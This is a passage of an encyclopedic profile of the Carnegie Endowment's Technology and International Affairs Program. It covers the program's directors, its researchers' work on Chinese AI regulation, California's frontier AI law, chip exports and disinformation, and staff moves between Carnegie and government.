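# The people of the Carnegie Technology and International Affairs Program: directors, researchers, arrivals and departures

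## What the program is and who has directed it

The Technology and International Affairs Program is the technology policy team of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, D.C., with other centers in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Carnegie was founded in 1910 and is separate from Carnegie Mellon University and the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Its researchers write on foreign policy and security under their own names, and Carnegie itself takes no position on policy questions. It started the program in July 2017, building on an existing cybersecurity project called the Cyber Policy Initiative. Five people are known to have led the program since.

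The program works on AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology and the information environment, a broad term for the channels through which a society gets and passes on information, true or false. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program*, the team chose these areas because they matter to world affairs, policymakers can still act on them in the near term, and too few independent analysts cover them well. AI is now the largest area. The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 home page for the program, *Technology and International Affairs*, lists three research strands for AI and one for each of the other areas. The AI strands cover geopolitics and security, the economies of poorer countries, and building institutions to govern the technology.

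Carnegie employs fellows and senior fellows as staff researchers. Visiting scholars, such as Alejandro Mayorkas, a former US secretary of homeland security, join for a limited time, often between other posts. Nonresident scholars contribute their names and some of their time but earn their living elsewhere. Among the program's nonresidents, Edna Conway runs the consultancy EMC Advisors, Shikoh Gitau heads the African technology company Qhala, and Bob Kolasky is a senior vice president at Exiger, which sells risk management services. Some people move between these categories. The Carnegie Endowment listed Anton Leicht, who studies the political economy of AI, as a visiting scholar in January 2026, and he was a fellow later that year. The published staff list is not a reliable headcount, because it keeps some people who have left, with "former" before their titles, and includes Jane Munga,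 whose post is in Carnegie's Africa Program.

### The first three directors

| Director | Term | Came from |
|---|---|---|
| Katherine Charlet | July 2017 to about late 2019 (end date unconfirmed) | US Department of Defense |
| Michael R. Nelson | December 2019 to June 2021 | Cloudflare |
| Marjory Blumenthal | 2021 to 2022 | RAND Corporation |
| Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson | 2024 (probably) to the present | Posts inside the program |

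The program dates from 2017, when the Carnegie Endowment named Katherine Charlet its director in a July 17 press release, *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program*. Charlet had spent the previous decade at the Defense Department and the White House, most recently as acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy. In that post she managed the department's cyber strategy, the development of its cyber capabilities and its partnerships with other countries. Earlier she had directed strategic planning at the National Security Council and led Pentagon teams on Afghanistan.

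When Charlet started, the Cyber Policy Initiative already had two co-directors, Ariel Levite and Tim Maurer. The program was meant to continue their work and launch new initiatives on AI and biotechnology. Charlet was an obvious choice for the cyber work. For the biotechnology work, she at least had a degree in molecular biology from Princeton and had once done research on science and security at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. Nothing in her published career before 2017 relates specifically to AI.

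It is less clear when Charlet left. The Carnegie Endowment's staff biography, *Katherine Charlet*, describes her as the program's former inaugural director but gives no departure date. The best clue is when her successor started. Charlet later worked at Google.

That successor was Michael R. Nelson. His dates come from a single weak source, a copy of his LinkedIn profile on the networking site Icebreaker. According to the profile, he directed the program from December 2019 to June 2021, then stayed on as a senior fellow. His current Carnegie biography omits the directorship, but sparks & honey's *Internet, Privacy, Security, Identity*, an undated speaker's profile from a consultancy, also lists him as director, so the title is not in doubt. The dates are plausible too, since he had left Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, in February 2019.

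Nelson came from internet policy, unlike Charlet, who came from defense. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Michael R. Nelson*, his career began in 1988 on the staff of a Senate science subcommittee, where he was the lead staffer for the High-Performance Computing Act. In 1993 he followed Vice President Al Gore to the White House to work on telecommunications, encryption and electronic commerce. He was later director of internet technology and strategy at IBM, taught at Georgetown University, worked as an analyst at Bloomberg Government and as a policy strategist at Microsoft, and opened Cloudflare's public policy office. As director of the Carnegie program, he described its subjects as digital technologies, biotechnologies and AI, so the 2017 mandate formally remained in place. The best-documented product of his term was a 2020 strategy for protecting the global financial system against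 cyberattacks, which came from the older cyber work.

Michael Nelson is easy to confuse with Arthur Nelson, one of the current co-directors. They were at Carnegie at the same time, so a reader who finds "Nelson, Carnegie technology program" in an old document needs the first name to tell them apart. Michael, often called "Mike", has a doctorate from MIT and is now a nonresident scholar in Carnegie's Asia Program. Arthur has a political science degree from the University of Toronto and rose through the technology program's ranks.

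Marjory Blumenthal was the next director. The National Academy of Public Administration's *Marjory Blumenthal* dates her directorship to 2021 and 2022, and *Marjory S. Blumenthal*, a biography from Michigan State University's Quello Center, gives its length as a year. If Michael Nelson's dates are right, that year probably ran from about mid-2021 to mid-2022. The OECD's *Marjory Blumenthal* lists her as the program's director for a 2022 conference on AI, which is consistent with those dates.

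Blumenthal's background was in science advice. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Marjory S Blumenthal*, she had built and run the computer science board of the US National Academies, served as executive director of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and then led a science and technology policy program at RAND, a large research organization. At RAND she had worked on how to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, so she came to Carnegie with more published work on AI than either of her predecessors. Her job at Carnegie was to strengthen its work on emerging technologies, but she had only a year to do it.

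She contributed to a study of cloud computing, the renting of computing power and storage from a few very large companies. In *Authors and Acknowledgements*, Levite, Pellerano and colleagues thank her for strategic guidance and "countless hours" of reviewing drafts. The program advertises Carnegie's long independence as protection against capture by industry or government. Yet Microsoft, one of the largest sellers of cloud services, paid for the project, and its experts helped the team understand the market. The Hewlett Foundation and Carnegie's trustees supported the program more generally. Carnegie bars donors from approving drafts or influencing findings, so the program's claim to independence depends on how well Carnegie enforces that rule.

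### The present co-directors

Carnegie announced Charlet's appointment with a press release. No such announcement has turned up for Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson, so the start of their joint term has to be inferred from the titles they used. Bateman was listed only as a senior fellow in a summary of findings that Bateman and Jackson (2024) drew from a report of January 31. On October 1 of that year, in *Impact of Disinformation and of Misinformation on the Work of Parliamentarians*, Bateman (2024) introduced himself to a Canadian parliamentary committee as senior fellow and co-director. He therefore probably became co-director in the eight months between, unless the January byline left out a title he already had. He held the post when he gave evidence in London on November 18, 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Jon Bateman*, and Carnegie still gave him that title in November 2026.

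Arthur Nelson's promotion is harder to date. The Aspen Security Forum's *Arthur Nelson* confirms that he was deputy director first, but that biography is undated. The two men presumably became co-directors together, since a co-director needs a partner. It is unknown who ran the program between Blumenthal's departure in 2022 and the first sign of the co-directors in 2024. Nelson may have done so as deputy for some of that time, but this is a guess.

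Carnegie has published no formal division of labor between Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson. Their official biographies describe both men as leading the team of experts, but their other duties differ. Nelson is in charge of research development, strategy, operations and policy engagement, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Arthur Nelson*. Bateman is also a senior fellow and is the more visible author. He hosts Carnegie's podcast *The World Unpacked* and teaches at Georgetown, according to the current version of the Carnegie Endowment's *Jon Bateman*. Nelson has also written and negotiated on technology policy, so the two men don't divide neatly into scholar and manager.

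Bateman came from the military and intelligence bureaucracy. An older version of the Carnegie Endowment's *Jon Bateman* gives the fullest account of his work there. At the Defense Intelligence Agency he led teams that assessed Iran's senior leaders, its internal stability and its cyber activities. In the Office of the Secretary of Defense he helped develop policies and organizations for military cyber operations. He then worked for General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as the first civilian to write a chairman's speeches and as lead analyst in the chairman's internal think tank. He has a law degree from Harvard.

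He started at Carnegie in cyber policy. The US-China Business Council's *What does the future of US-China decoupling look like?*, an interview about his 2022 report, still listed him as a fellow in the Cyber Policy Initiative. By that December he was a senior fellow, according to NSI's *US-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022), a summary of a talk he gave in a series on future military conditions. Some of his Carnegie writing is close to his earlier work at the Pentagon. Before the 2022 report, he wrote a proposal to reform insurance against catastrophic or state-sponsored cyberattacks, and after it, a military assessment of Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine.

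Bateman (2022) widened his range with *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, a report published on April 25, 2022. "Decoupling" means deliberately cutting ties between two countries' technology industries, for instance by limiting trade, investment or shared research. Bateman wrote that a partial separation was already well under way, but that Washington had no strategy for deciding where to stop, so it could do too little or too much. He thought it was more likely to do too much, which would damage the United States itself. In *Key Takeaways from “U.S.-China Technological ‘Decoupling’”*, Bateman (2022) recommended that the government invest boldly at home, in research, education and many other areas, and restrict ties with China only narrowly, in a few strategic technologies.

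A reader could accept the argument and still favor tight controls on a particular technology, if it counted as one of the strategic few. Most of the practical dispute is therefore over which technologies belong on that list, which the word "narrow" does not settle. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, praised the report warmly in its foreword, so his praise is more an endorsement than a review.

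Bateman's other large work is on disinformation, meaning falsehoods spread on purpose. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), he and Dean Jackson reviewed the main proposals for fighting it, from fact-checking to foreign sanctions to changes in social media algorithms. Drawing on hundreds of studies, they assessed how much researchers know about each measure, how well it seems to work, and whether it could be applied at scale. No measure did well on all three counts. They recommended a portfolio of quick measures with decent evidence behind them, such as fact-checking and labels on posts, and slow, expensive bets on local journalism and media literacy.

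In his Canadian testimony, Bateman also warned that most false content in democracies comes from domestic sources such as politicians, activists and ordinary citizens, so a policy built around foreign interference misses the larger part of the problem. He added that anyone who labels a statement as disinformation has to appeal to some authority on what is true, which people in a democracy may reasonably dispute. He still thought the danger was real, and his clearest example was the claim that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen. In January 2024, Bateman and Jackson were unsure that generative AI would transform disinformation. It could make false material more realistic and more personal, but they doubted that these qualities are what drive people's beliefs.

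Although the two reports cover different subjects, in both Bateman takes the threat seriously and worries that a government in a hurry will overreach. His approach may also reflect the habits of an intelligence analyst, especially in the way the disinformation guide separates how much researchers know about a measure from how well it seems to work. More recently he has turned to AI, co-writing a report with Scott Singer and others on putting California's policy for the most advanced models into practice. Singer, a fellow in the program, also co-directs the China AI Initiative, which the program shares with Carnegie's Asia Program.

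Arthur Nelson's career before Carnegie was shorter and mostly outside the US government. He worked on election security at Elections Ontario, which runs the Canadian province's elections, and on international governance at the G20 Research Group, then became a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. At Carnegie he co-wrote the 2020 financial strategy. He also helped launch its work on the digital side of the war in Ukraine, including a G7-endorsed network of 48 technology companies, governments and nonprofit groups that worked to strengthen the country's information environment. He has led or joined Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial expert talks held alongside official diplomacy, with Germany, Australia, China and India. As deputy director he already oversaw research development, strategic planning and policy engagement. His current role adds operations, so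 the promotion seems to have recognized work he was largely doing already.

### The chain above the directors

The program's directors report to one of the vice presidents for studies who supervise Carnegie's research programs. In 2017 that was George Perkovich, whom Carnegie named with Charlet as a leader of the new program. Corey Hinderstein now holds that role. She joined Carnegie in February 2025, a month after leaving government, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former US Nuclear Arms Control Official Joins Carnegie* (2025). She had been acting principal deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, and had run its nonproliferation work. Before that she was a vice president at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit.

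Hinderstein oversees two other programs, one on nuclear policy and one on sustainability, climate and geopolitics. The Carnegie Endowment's *Corey Hinderstein* lists her main subjects as nuclear strategy, security and nonproliferation, along with emerging technologies of strategic consequence. Carnegie staff combined nuclear and technology work before she arrived. Levite, who co-directed the Cyber Policy Initiative in 2017, later held posts in both that initiative and the Nuclear Policy Program. Having an arms control specialist in charge gives the program ready access to people who know inspection and verification, though it does not prove that the program treats AI as an arms control problem.

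Carnegie's president ranks above its vice presidents. William Burns, who was president when the program began, called the program one of the institution's most important new initiatives. Mariano-Florentino "Tino" Cuéllar came from the Supreme Court of California to succeed him on November 1, 2021 (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). The co-directors' term began under Cuéllar, who led Carnegie for nearly five years.

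Avril Haines became the eleventh president of the Carnegie Endowment on September 28, 2026, the date the Endowment had set in June (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). She was US director of national intelligence from 2021 to 2025. Before that, she was deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency and principal deputy national security adviser in the Obama White House. She studied physics before training as a lawyer.

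In late November 2026, two months into Haines's presidency, the Carnegie Endowment's *Senior Leadership* still listed Hinderstein as overseeing the same three programs, and Bateman was still co-director. Two months is too short to tell whether Haines means to keep this arrangement.

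## The researchers and how their expertise shaped the agenda

Researchers other than the co-directors do much of the program's best-known work on AI. The most prominent of them, Matt Sheehan, is not formally part of the program.

### Matt Sheehan and the making of Chinese AI rules

Sheehan started out as a reporter. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and was the World Post's first China correspondent, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan*. His personal website still lists his reporting, including accounts of 39 hours among workers traveling for the Lunar New Year and of a villager who went to prison for a murder he had confessed to under torture. After returning from China, he led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank. His projects include the Global AI Talent Tracker, which maps where top AI researchers train and later work.

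Sheehan reads and speaks Mandarin, so he could investigate who writes China's AI rules and how particular provisions get into them, questions he thought foreign commentators were skipping. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he complained that people abroad either dismissed the rules as meaningless or used them as a political prop. To "reverse engineer" the rules, he broke the finished text of a regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, and traced each one back to its origin. He sorted the influences he found into a "policy funnel" of four layers: conditions in the real world, the ideology of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party, public and scholarly debate, and the bureaucracies that do the drafting.

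The 2023 paper covered China's rules on recommendation algorithms (software that chooses what people see online) and synthetic media such as deepfakes, and its draft rules on generative AI. Control of information was a central goal of all three. Sheehan also found that Chinese regulators were building reusable tools. For the first set of rules, they created a registry in which developers must report how they trained and deployed an algorithm, and they used it again for the next two.

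In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), the second paper of the series, Sheehan followed individual provisions back to their sources. In 2020 a Chinese magazine article, drawing on research by labor sociologists, described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed drivers into dangerous schedules. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year regulators had added protections for such workers to a rule they had first conceived as a way to control online news. Companies had influence too. The technology firm Tencent popularized the bland term "deep synthesis", which replaced "deepfakes" in the final regulation. Sheehan concluded that top leaders set the general direction, while mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers supply most of the content.

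This is persuasive for the cases he traced. But starting from finished rules mostly turns up ideas that succeeded, and the proposals the party leadership blocked may be the best evidence of its power. Sheehan also hoped to predict new rules, though his record at this is less clear. In 2023 he expected China to release a national AI law in the years ahead, but by February 2024 he was describing a debate over whether to write one.

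His language skills mattered most in his work on AI safety, which here means preventing catastrophes caused by very capable systems. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so an official promise of AI *anquan* may refer to runaway machines, hacking or political censorship. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) interpreted a party document of July 2024 that called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The clause appeared in a passage on public emergencies, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, and the document dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. From this he inferred that the party had large-scale dangers to the public in mind, though later official commentary was inconsistent about which ones.

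Sheehan also had evidence from Chinese scientists. Wen Gao, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory and once led a Politburo study session on AI, had co-written a 2021 paper warning that uncontrolled self-improving AI would end in catastrophe. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, had signed international warnings. Sheehan was careful about what this proved, since China also had diplomatic reasons to join global safety talks. He suggested that a future test would be whether Beijing created something like the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, whose core job is to test advanced models.

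His more recent work turns these findings into advice. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", under which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and the two exchange some testing methods and warnings. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. He concedes that the approach might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

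In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in an essay. China's foreign ministry called the essay fearmongering, which many observers took as a flat refusal. Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, also drew on Chinese business media and private conversations. They found that the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei had written about China, against which he had called for tighter export controls. They also found that some influential people were interested in a slowdown, although much of the wider technology and policy community distrusted his motives or doubted that one could work. They thought the difference between skepticism and rejection mattered for policy. Readers cannot check the private conversations, which are the best evidence of interest.

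### Scott Singer, from Chinese institutions to California law

Scott Singer came to AI from international relations. He has a doctorate in the subject from Oxford, co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab and studied Chinese in Taipei, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer*. His first major Carnegie paper on China took up the test that Sheehan had set.

In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they presented as their country's version of an AI safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied the association in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. They found that it was a coalition of existing institutions centered on Tsinghua University, where it has its address and phone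 number. Its main function was to represent China abroad. Some member laboratories test models, but the association itself did not, and it placed no requirements on Chinese companies.

China had therefore met only half of Sheehan's standard, because it had an institution but testing was not that institution's core job. Singer and his co-authors thought the experts involved were sincerely worried about catastrophe, while the government probably supported the association mostly to take part in global discussions. They still counted the association as a victory for those experts, because it gave them a formal platform and more influence at home.

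Singer's most visible work is a report on AI policy for California, which has little to do with China. In September 2024, the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill and asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, to advise him on what to do instead. Singer and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford were the lead writers of the resulting report, which appeared in June 2025. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor and a nonresident scholar in the program, was a senior adviser.

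Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, built their advice on the phrase "trust but verify". "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. The writers thought that their developers disclosed too little for anyone outside to judge the risks, so they gave priority to measures that would produce evidence:

- public disclosure of safety practices and testing before release
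- legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who evaluate models
- a system for reporting harm after release
- thresholds, based for instance on computing power or number of users, that the state can revise as the technology changes

They also argued that lawmakers need not wait for harm to occur, and that simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries count as evidence. They took no position on any bill and wrote as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

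Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, gives companies and the public a way to report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and protects whistleblowers. All three measures match the report's advice. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) credits the report, though its summary of the law does not include the outside evaluations that the report recommended. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* credits the working group with helping to lay the groundwork. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier vetoed bill, so the drive for a law began before the report, and Singer and his colleagues probably had more influence on what the law contains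 than on whether one passed.

He has since continued to work on California policy, writing the follow-up report with Bateman and others and helping to conceive and draft a state agency's proposals for strengthening the law. He also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Singer also convenes Track 2 dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026) gives an example of why official talks can fail. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. By May 2026 he thought a narrower conversation had become possible, because Chinese laboratories had begun to run their own tests for extreme risks. He wanted the two sides to compare testing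 methods, such as how to organize "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave, but not to share the specialist biological knowledge that goes into some models. Like Sheehan, he rejects any trade of chips for safety promises.

The two governments agreed to start an AI dialogue after their leaders met that month. Track 2 talks are private, so outsiders cannot tell whether Singer's talks contributed to the decision.

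### The China AI Initiative

Singer co-directs the China AI Initiative with Sheehan, who works in the Asia Program. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China AI Initiative*, the team studies China's AI sector through Chinese-language sources, fieldwork and data, brings together experts from both countries, and tries to build a wider community of analysts.

Ten people were on the team in late 2026, seven of them from the technology program. Besides Singer, these were:

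- Arthur Nelson
- Pavlo Zvenyhorodskyi, a senior research analyst
- Nick Corvino and Lucy Luo, visiting researchers
- Zilan Qian and Leia Wang, nonresident scholars

Sheehan and a research assistant, Sophie Zhuang, came from the Asia Program. The tenth member, Dan Baer, directs Carnegie's Europe Program.

Sheehan's biography lists Asia as his only affiliation, and Carnegie publishes his papers under the Asia Program. The technology program's staff list omits him, although it includes Jane Munga of the Africa Program. People often place him in the technology program because he writes about AI, most of his project's team works there, and Carnegie files the project's page under that program.

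No launch announcement for the initiative has turned up. Carnegie updates old web pages, so the project's label on Sheehan's 2023 paper does not show that the project existed then. A blog copied the May article by Singer (2026) two days after it appeared, and the author's note in that copy lists him as a fellow, without the co-directorship mentioned in Carnegie's current version. The initiative therefore probably began, or at least got its present leadership, after mid-May 2026. Its name may have been unsettled at first, since one copy of the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* uses "U.S.-China AI Initiative".

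Zvenyhorodskyi specializes in Chinese robotics. In a paper on "embodied AI" (AI that operates machines in the physical world), he and Singer concluded that Chinese leaders expect true dominance in AI to come from such systems. If the paper is right, American policymakers who compare the two countries only by their chatbots are missing much of what China is trying to do.

### Exports, political economy and information

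Sam Winter-Levy had no obvious background in computer chips. He studied English literature at Oxford, worked as an editor at *Foreign Affairs* and reported for *The Economist*, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Sam Winter-Levy*. But his doctorate in politics from Princeton was on at least a related problem, the strategic costs and benefits of proxy warfare, in which a state fights through others. A government that arms a partner gains influence but loses some control over what the partner does, much like a government that lets a partner buy its best chips.

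*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), from December 2024, examines how the United States could reconcile security worries with commercial interests when it led in a technology that other countries wanted. The Gulf states were a hard case because they could offer capital and energy and wanted a major role in AI. The article draws on dozens of interviews, conducted over three months, with the small group of people likely to influence the incoming Trump administration (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Winter-Levy sorted their views into three competing visions of American strategy. His reporting experience probably helped him do this as much as his doctorate did.

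A month later the departing Biden administration published its "AI diffusion rule", which set three tiers of export restrictions. Winter-Levy explained in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that the rule covered both advanced chips and model weights, the numbers that encode a trained AI system. In May 2025 he and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a fellow who has since left, considered what should replace it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage in deals with individual countries.

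These goals conflict. Strict limits help with control, but they cost American companies sales and may send buyers to other suppliers. Using chips as leverage requires discretion to treat countries differently, which makes the rules less predictable for sellers. Anyone who proposes a simpler rule has to choose which goal to give up.

Winter-Levy has since paid more attention to promoting AI exports. In *The Other AI Race*, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) proposed a strategy for exporting American AI to poorer countries. In March 2026 he published recommendations for the government's AI exports program. The Institute for Progress' page on him, *Sam Winter-Levy*, lists him as a Carnegie fellow.

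Anton Leicht studies political economy, or how the interests of companies, voters and governments affect what policy is possible. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) responded to Amodei's proposal within three days. Leicht treated the proposal as a coordination problem. First, companies would have to agree on what a slower pace means, such as a limit on models' capabilities or on the computing power used to build new ones. Then they would need a way to check on each other, perhaps through independent evaluators inside each company. Finally, the government would have to remove legal barriers to cooperation and bind any company that refused to join, because one major developer staying out could leave almost as much risk as before. Leicht saw little sign of that last step, since President Trump was not interested and Congress seemed unlikely to act in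 time.

In the same article, Singer wrote that Beijing had rejected a slowdown, though he doubted its position was permanent. Two months later, Sheehan and Zhuang, who had more time and more Chinese sources, gave a more detailed account.

Alicia Wanless directs the Information Environment Project, which covers more than the falsehoods that Bateman and Jackson dealt with in their guide. She wrote *The Information Animal*, a book about people, technology and the competition to define reality, and was a technical adviser to the Aspen Institute's Commission on Information Disorder.

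### Did the staff set the agenda?

AI was in the program's mandate from the start, under Charlet, who had no published background in it. It therefore doesn't fit the simplest account of expertise driving the agenda, in which new topics appear after the people who know them arrive. Start dates for most of the current researchers are not known, but the AI work described here dates from 2023 onward.

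Biotechnology has been in the mandate as long as AI, but no fellow or senior fellow on the Carnegie Endowment's staff list is listed as specializing in it. A visiting scholar, Lucas Fluegel, covers it, and Corvino works partly on biosecurity. Biotechnology also has fewer research strands than AI. Without resident specialists, the program has evidently produced less work on the subject, though Carnegie may also have hired fewer specialists because the subject was a lower priority.

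Sheehan offers the strongest evidence that expertise shaped the agenda. He was researching Chinese technology before he came to Carnegie, and he brought the languages and habits that his series required. Even so, he wrote about AI regulation after China had started regulating AI. The evidence is weaker for Winter-Levy. Nothing in his training suggested that he would write about chips, and his articles closely followed the government's schedule, as the export rule was promised, published and then expected to be repealed.

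Outside events explain a good deal of the timing. After Amodei's essay, Leicht and Singer wrote about a slowdown in September, and Sheehan and Zhuang did so in November. Researchers with no formal tie to the technology program also wrote about AI. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, an article from Carnegie's American Statecraft Program, criticized both governments and the AI industry for letting a September summit pass without action. When AI dominates the news, a foreign policy think tank will cover it whoever is on its technology staff. Expertise has more effect on the angle. Leicht treated the slowdown as a coordination problem, while Sheehan treated it as a problem of translation and sources.

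The president's interests had a clear effect in at least one case. Newsom's request went to Cuéllar personally, and it led to the program's best-documented influence on American law. Singer had trained in international relations and Chinese, but the assignment seems to have made him a specialist in California's AI policy. Cuéllar still needed someone who could do the writing.

The influence of funders is the hardest to assess. Neither the program's public description nor the China AI Initiative's names a funder. Carnegie's rule on donors protects findings, but it does not determine who chooses the subject. Even if Microsoft did not influence any of the cloud study's conclusions, its funding may have led to more research on cloud computing than there would otherwise have been. There is no comparable evidence that a donor chose the topics of the AI work, but the two descriptions contain too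 little information about funding to rule it out.

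## Moves between the program, government and companies

Several people have moved between the program and the governments and companies it studies, a pattern often called the revolving door. The fullest example is Tim Maurer, who left Carnegie for the Biden administration, came back, and then left again.

### Tim Maurer and the cyber work

Maurer worked with refugees and in the humanitarian field for several years, including for the United Nations in Rwanda, before he turned to cybersecurity. By 2015 he was head of research for the cybersecurity initiative at New America, another Washington think tank. The Carnegie Endowment announced his appointment that October in *Carnegie Appoints Expert for New Cyberpolicy Initiative* (2015). His job was to help lead a project on norms for offensive cyber operations, meaning shared expectations about what states should not do to each other's computers.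 He went on to co-direct the Cyber Policy Initiative with Ariel Levite, and by early 2021 his title was director. His 2018 book, *Cyber Mercenaries*, covers governments that use hackers as proxies.

His biggest project at Carnegie was on banks. In March 2017 he, Levite and George Perkovich published a paper proposing a global norm against tampering with financial data. Finance suited such a norm because even hostile states depend on many of the same banks and payment systems. The paper began a series that also included work by outsiders. Brauchle, Göbel and colleagues at Germany's central bank wrote a later paper on cyber risk and the financial system.

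In July 2019 Maurer and Taylor also published the project's "tool box" for banks, a set of one-page guides and checklists mainly for small and medium-sized institutions with little security expertise. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Protecting Financial Stability*, the original sponsor was the SWIFT Institute, which is linked to the messaging network that banks use to arrange payments. The International Monetary Fund and the bank Standard Chartered were among the partners.

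Maurer and Arthur Nelson, now the program's co-director, wrote a more ambitious strategy, *International Strategy to Better Protect the Financial System Against Cyber Threats*, which addressed governments and industry together. It came out on November 18, 2020, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. Maurer and Nelson (2020) thought the timing mattered because the pandemic was speeding up the move to digital finance, and a single serious incident could destroy the trust that move depended on.

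They saw fragmentation as the main weakness. In an article published by the IMF (2021), they wrote that only a handful of countries had built effective working relationships among their own financial authorities, police, diplomats and the other bodies involved. Their first principle was therefore to clarify who is responsible for what. They also wanted closer cooperation between countries, and among government agencies, financial firms and technology companies. The first of their priorities was cyber resilience, the ability to keep working through an attack and recover from it.

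The two also argued that poorer countries were at risk because many people there had skipped traditional banking and gone straight to mobile payments, which gave hackers a large and weakly defended target. In the version of the article that CNN (2021) ran that March, they warned that attacks on these countries were growing but got less attention than attacks on rich ones.

More than 200 people and organizations in government, financial regulation, industry and academia gave Carnegie feedback on the strategy, according to Cybil Portal, an online library of cybersecurity projects. Carnegie hoped to inform the G20 and G7 groups of large economies, the bodies that set financial standards, and the annual gatherings of the World Economic Forum and the Munich Security Conference.

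No evidence has turned up that the G20 or the G7 formally adopted the strategy. There is more evidence of uptake for the tool box, which has an updated edition in ten languages and later gained the World Bank and ICBA, a trade group for American community banks, as partners. But these partnerships don't show how many users it has or that it made any bank safer.

### Maurer in government, and what he left behind

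Maurer served on President Biden's transition team for national security and foreign policy before joining the Department of Homeland Security as a political appointee. He became senior counselor for cybersecurity to Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas. CyberScoop's *Tim Maurer takes front office DHS cybersecurity job advising Mayorkas* reported the move on February 16, 2021, three months after the strategy appeared. Earlier holders of the title include Chris Krebs, who later ran the department's cybersecurity agency.

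By April, Maurer was explaining the department's plan for a series of 60-day "sprints" on urgent problems (Mitchell, 2021, *DHS’ Maurer*). The first was on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. He admitted that 60 days would not solve the problem but said a sprint would raise its priority. Weeks later, a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major supplier of fuel to the eastern United States. Maurer helped coordinate the department's response, and later its preparations before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

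Maurer then moved to the White House National Security Council as director for technology and democracy. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tim Maurer*, his work there included internet freedom during the 2022 protests in Iran, the misuse of commercial spyware, and AI policy consistent with democratic principles. He also co-chaired a working group with the European Union on data and technology platforms.

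There is only modest evidence that Maurer carried Carnegie's ideas into government. Little of his known government work concerned banks, and his White House job was even further from the 2020 strategy. The sprints depended on cooperation between government and industry, which the strategy had also recommended, but most American cybersecurity plans depend on it too. He probably brought expertise and contacts more than a particular proposal.

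His government service ended in 2023. He returned to Carnegie as a senior fellow in the technology program and has since left, but Carnegie does not say when. No announcement of his next job has turned up. His old Carnegie biography also mentions a nonresident fellowship at Stanford, which may no longer be current.

The cyber work continued without him, though it became less distinct. In September 2021, Carnegie's Erica Borghard wrote a brief for the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. Borghard (2021) argued that banks and governments needed to go beyond sharing information about attacks and routinely work together on common threats. She cited the Maurer and Nelson strategy and her own 2018 paper, so she was continuing an older line of Carnegie research. The Cyber Policy Initiative still existed in 2022, and the program later absorbed it.

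Nelson, the junior author, was a research analyst when the strategy came out. The senior author left Carnegie for government, but Nelson stayed and now helps decide what the program studies.

### From office to Carnegie, and from Carnegie to Google

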